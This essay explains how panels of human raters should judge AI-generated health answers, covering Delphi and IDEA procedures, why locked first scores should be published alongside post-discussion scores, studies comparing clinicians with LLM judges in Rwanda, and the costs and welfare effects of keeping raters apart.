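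Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a junior rater can contradict a pharmacist without awkwardness, and the pharmacist can change their answer without embarrassment. But people can still move towards the group's average. The Zurich students who saw only averages did something close to a Delphi without reasons, and their estimates converged much more than they improved.

The IDEA protocol, which researchers in Australia developed for expert forecasts, adds a conversation. It has four steps:

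1. **Investigate.** Each person looks into the question and privately gives an estimate. For a quantity, this means a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the truth.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the group compares evidence and checks that everyone has understood the question in the same way.
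3. **Estimate.** Each person privately gives a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second estimates. Nobody has to agree with anyone else.

The evidence for these procedures is encouraging but comes mostly from forecasts and factual estimates. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi with combining people's separate first answers. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, it did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They found no consistent evidence that it was better than other structured procedures. They also criticised much of the research for testing students on general-knowledge questions rather than experts on problems in their own field.

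Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 with 76 people, who forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates nearly always beat individual ones, and both improved after discussion, partly because it cleared up ambiguous wording. But everyone took part in the discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from a second try. Clearer wording should help raters too, since they often disagree about what a guideline means.

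### The five raters go through the stages

A version for raters has five stages: rate, lock, reveal, discuss and rate again. Raters could use it to judge the answer that tells a parent to repeat a dose every four hours but gives no daily maximum. Each rater scores the answer alone from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 means "safe", and writes a short reason. The software locks the scores and shows them to the group without names.

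In the discussion, one rater points out that a dose every four hours adds up to six a day. Another finds in the handbook that the limit for this medicine is four. They then score the answer again in private.

| Rater | Locked first score | Reason | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | The dose is correct | 2 |
| B | 5 | It matches the chart | 2 |
| C | 4 | Correct but brief | 4 |
| D | 2 | No daily maximum | 1 |
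| E | 1 | A parent could give six doses | 1 |
| **Mean** | **3.4** | | **2.0** |
| **Verdict** | **Safe, 3–2** | | **Unsafe, 4–1** |

Rater C still thinks the answer is safe because parents will read the limit on the bottle. The procedure doesn't require C to agree, and C's dissent stays in the data.

The organiser should publish both columns. The second verdict is a better guide to whether parents should see the answer. The first shows how easily people miss the omission, and what a panel would have concluded without talking. Writing that four independent raters found the answer unsafe would be misleading, because only two did so on their own.

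The raters don't need to discuss all 200 answers. If they discuss only those on which their first verdicts were split, the published summary might look like this, with invented figures:

| What to publish | Figure |
|---|---|
| Answers with unanimous first verdicts | 110 of 200 |
| Average kappa before discussion | 0.48 |
| Answers discussed | 90 |
| Majority verdicts that changed | 14 (12 to "unsafe", 2 to "safe") |
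| Changes that an outside expert judged correct | 11 of 14 |
| Answers still split after discussion | 20 |
| Average kappa after discussion | 0.91 |

Discussion corrected 11 verdicts and made three correct ones wrong, so it raised the panel's accuracy by eight answers in 200, or four percentage points. Nobody could calculate this without the locked scores. Readers who saw only the final kappa of 0.91 would think the guidelines left almost nothing to argue about, and readers who saw only the kappa of 0.48 from before the discussion would not know that the raters had resolved most of their differences.

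### Two studies that reconciled their ratings

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) used a shorter procedure in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which compared AI judges with clinicians in Rwanda. Six clinicians worked in two groups, each with two evaluators and a supervisor. The evaluators independently scored answers to health workers' questions, using a scale of 1 to 5 for each of 11 criteria. They then met with the supervisor, who led a discussion of any scores more than one point apart. They only had to get within a point of each other, but could not for 18 of the 524 question-and-answer pairs, which the researchers dropped from the analysis.

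The one-point threshold saves time. A 3 and a 4 may reflect only different habits, while a 5 and a 2 suggest that one clinician noticed something the other didn't. But the threshold also lets evaluators end a discussion easily, since either can move a score by a point or two without being persuaded. Dropping the unresolved pairs also removes some of the hardest cases. These were only 3.4% of the total, but an answer that doctors can't agree about may be one that a safety evaluation most needs to include.

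Williams and colleagues did not record how scores changed in the meetings, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot say how the consensus relates to the clinicians' original opinions. The comparison with AI judges is also uneven, because the clinicians had already talked through their larger differences, while each AI judge had scored alone. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55 among the clinicians and 0.50 among the five AI judges. Average kappa between pairs was instead higher for the AI judges, at 0.53 compared with 0.32 for the clinicians, and that gap would probably have been wider before the meetings.

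An earlier paper on the same ratings, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* by Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), describes the scores that remained after discussion as "two sets of independent scores". Readers who took this literally would overestimate how much information a second score adds. The lack of independence probably doesn't overturn the paper's main result, because the best model outscored local general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points, but it could make smaller differences look more certain than they are.

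Williams and colleagues defend their method by comparing it to clinical guidelines, which experts also agree on through structured discussion. This is a sensible way to produce a reference standard, but they could also have kept a copy of the first scores with almost no effort and without interfering with the method.

Reporting agreement can be useful even when raters settle their differences by discussion, although Mei and colleagues suggest that papers may not need to report it then. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reported a final count of 11 corrected answers out of 25 altered ones, but readers who saw only that count would not know that any of the answers were open to dispute. Before reconciliation, one rater had counted 13 and the other 11, and they had disagreed about four of the 25. They had agreed on only 68% of the answers on a more detailed five-label scale, so the researchers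 based their conclusions on the simpler distinction between corrected and not corrected. The researchers also released the original labels and the three rules they used to settle disagreements.

### The costs of keeping raters apart

An isolated rater can repeat a misreading many times before anyone notices. One of the five might misjudge dozens of answers, for example, by thinking the guidelines cover only the single dose. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, raters sometimes took the label "no regression" to mean that an answer had not got worse, when it meant the answer had been right to begin with. The researchers renamed it "already correct".

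Working in small batches limits the damage. After every 20 answers, the organiser can compare the locked ratings and privately ask anyone who differs from the others in a consistent way to explain why. The organiser should also ask about some answers on which the rater agreed with everyone else. Otherwise raters will soon learn that disagreeing leads to questions, and some will stop disagreeing.

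Separate ratings are expensive, especially from experts. The Rwandan clinicians earned about $9.17 for each answer, so five separate ratings of 200 answers would cost $9,170. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the clinicians' rate. The most expensive AI judge in Williams and colleagues' study cost about 12 cents per answer, but it matched the clinicians' consensus on only four of the 11 criteria, and no other judge matched more. Newer models may do better, but an organiser still needs some human ratings to find out.

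Isolation can also be bad for raters. If they can't talk to each other, they can't compare pay, warn one another about faulty software or get support after a day of reading disturbing material. Some Gemini raters already complain of working in silos. An employer could also use the need for independent ratings as an excuse to stop workers from organising. US federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay and conditions with one another, but it doesn't cover independent contractors, and many raters are contractors.

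An organiser can avoid most of this harm by letting raters talk but restricting what they discuss. Raters can discuss pay, deadlines, software and their own wellbeing at any time, preferably in a channel the organiser doesn't read. They can discuss practice items during training, and live items once everyone has locked a first rating. Until then, questions about a live item should go only to the organiser.
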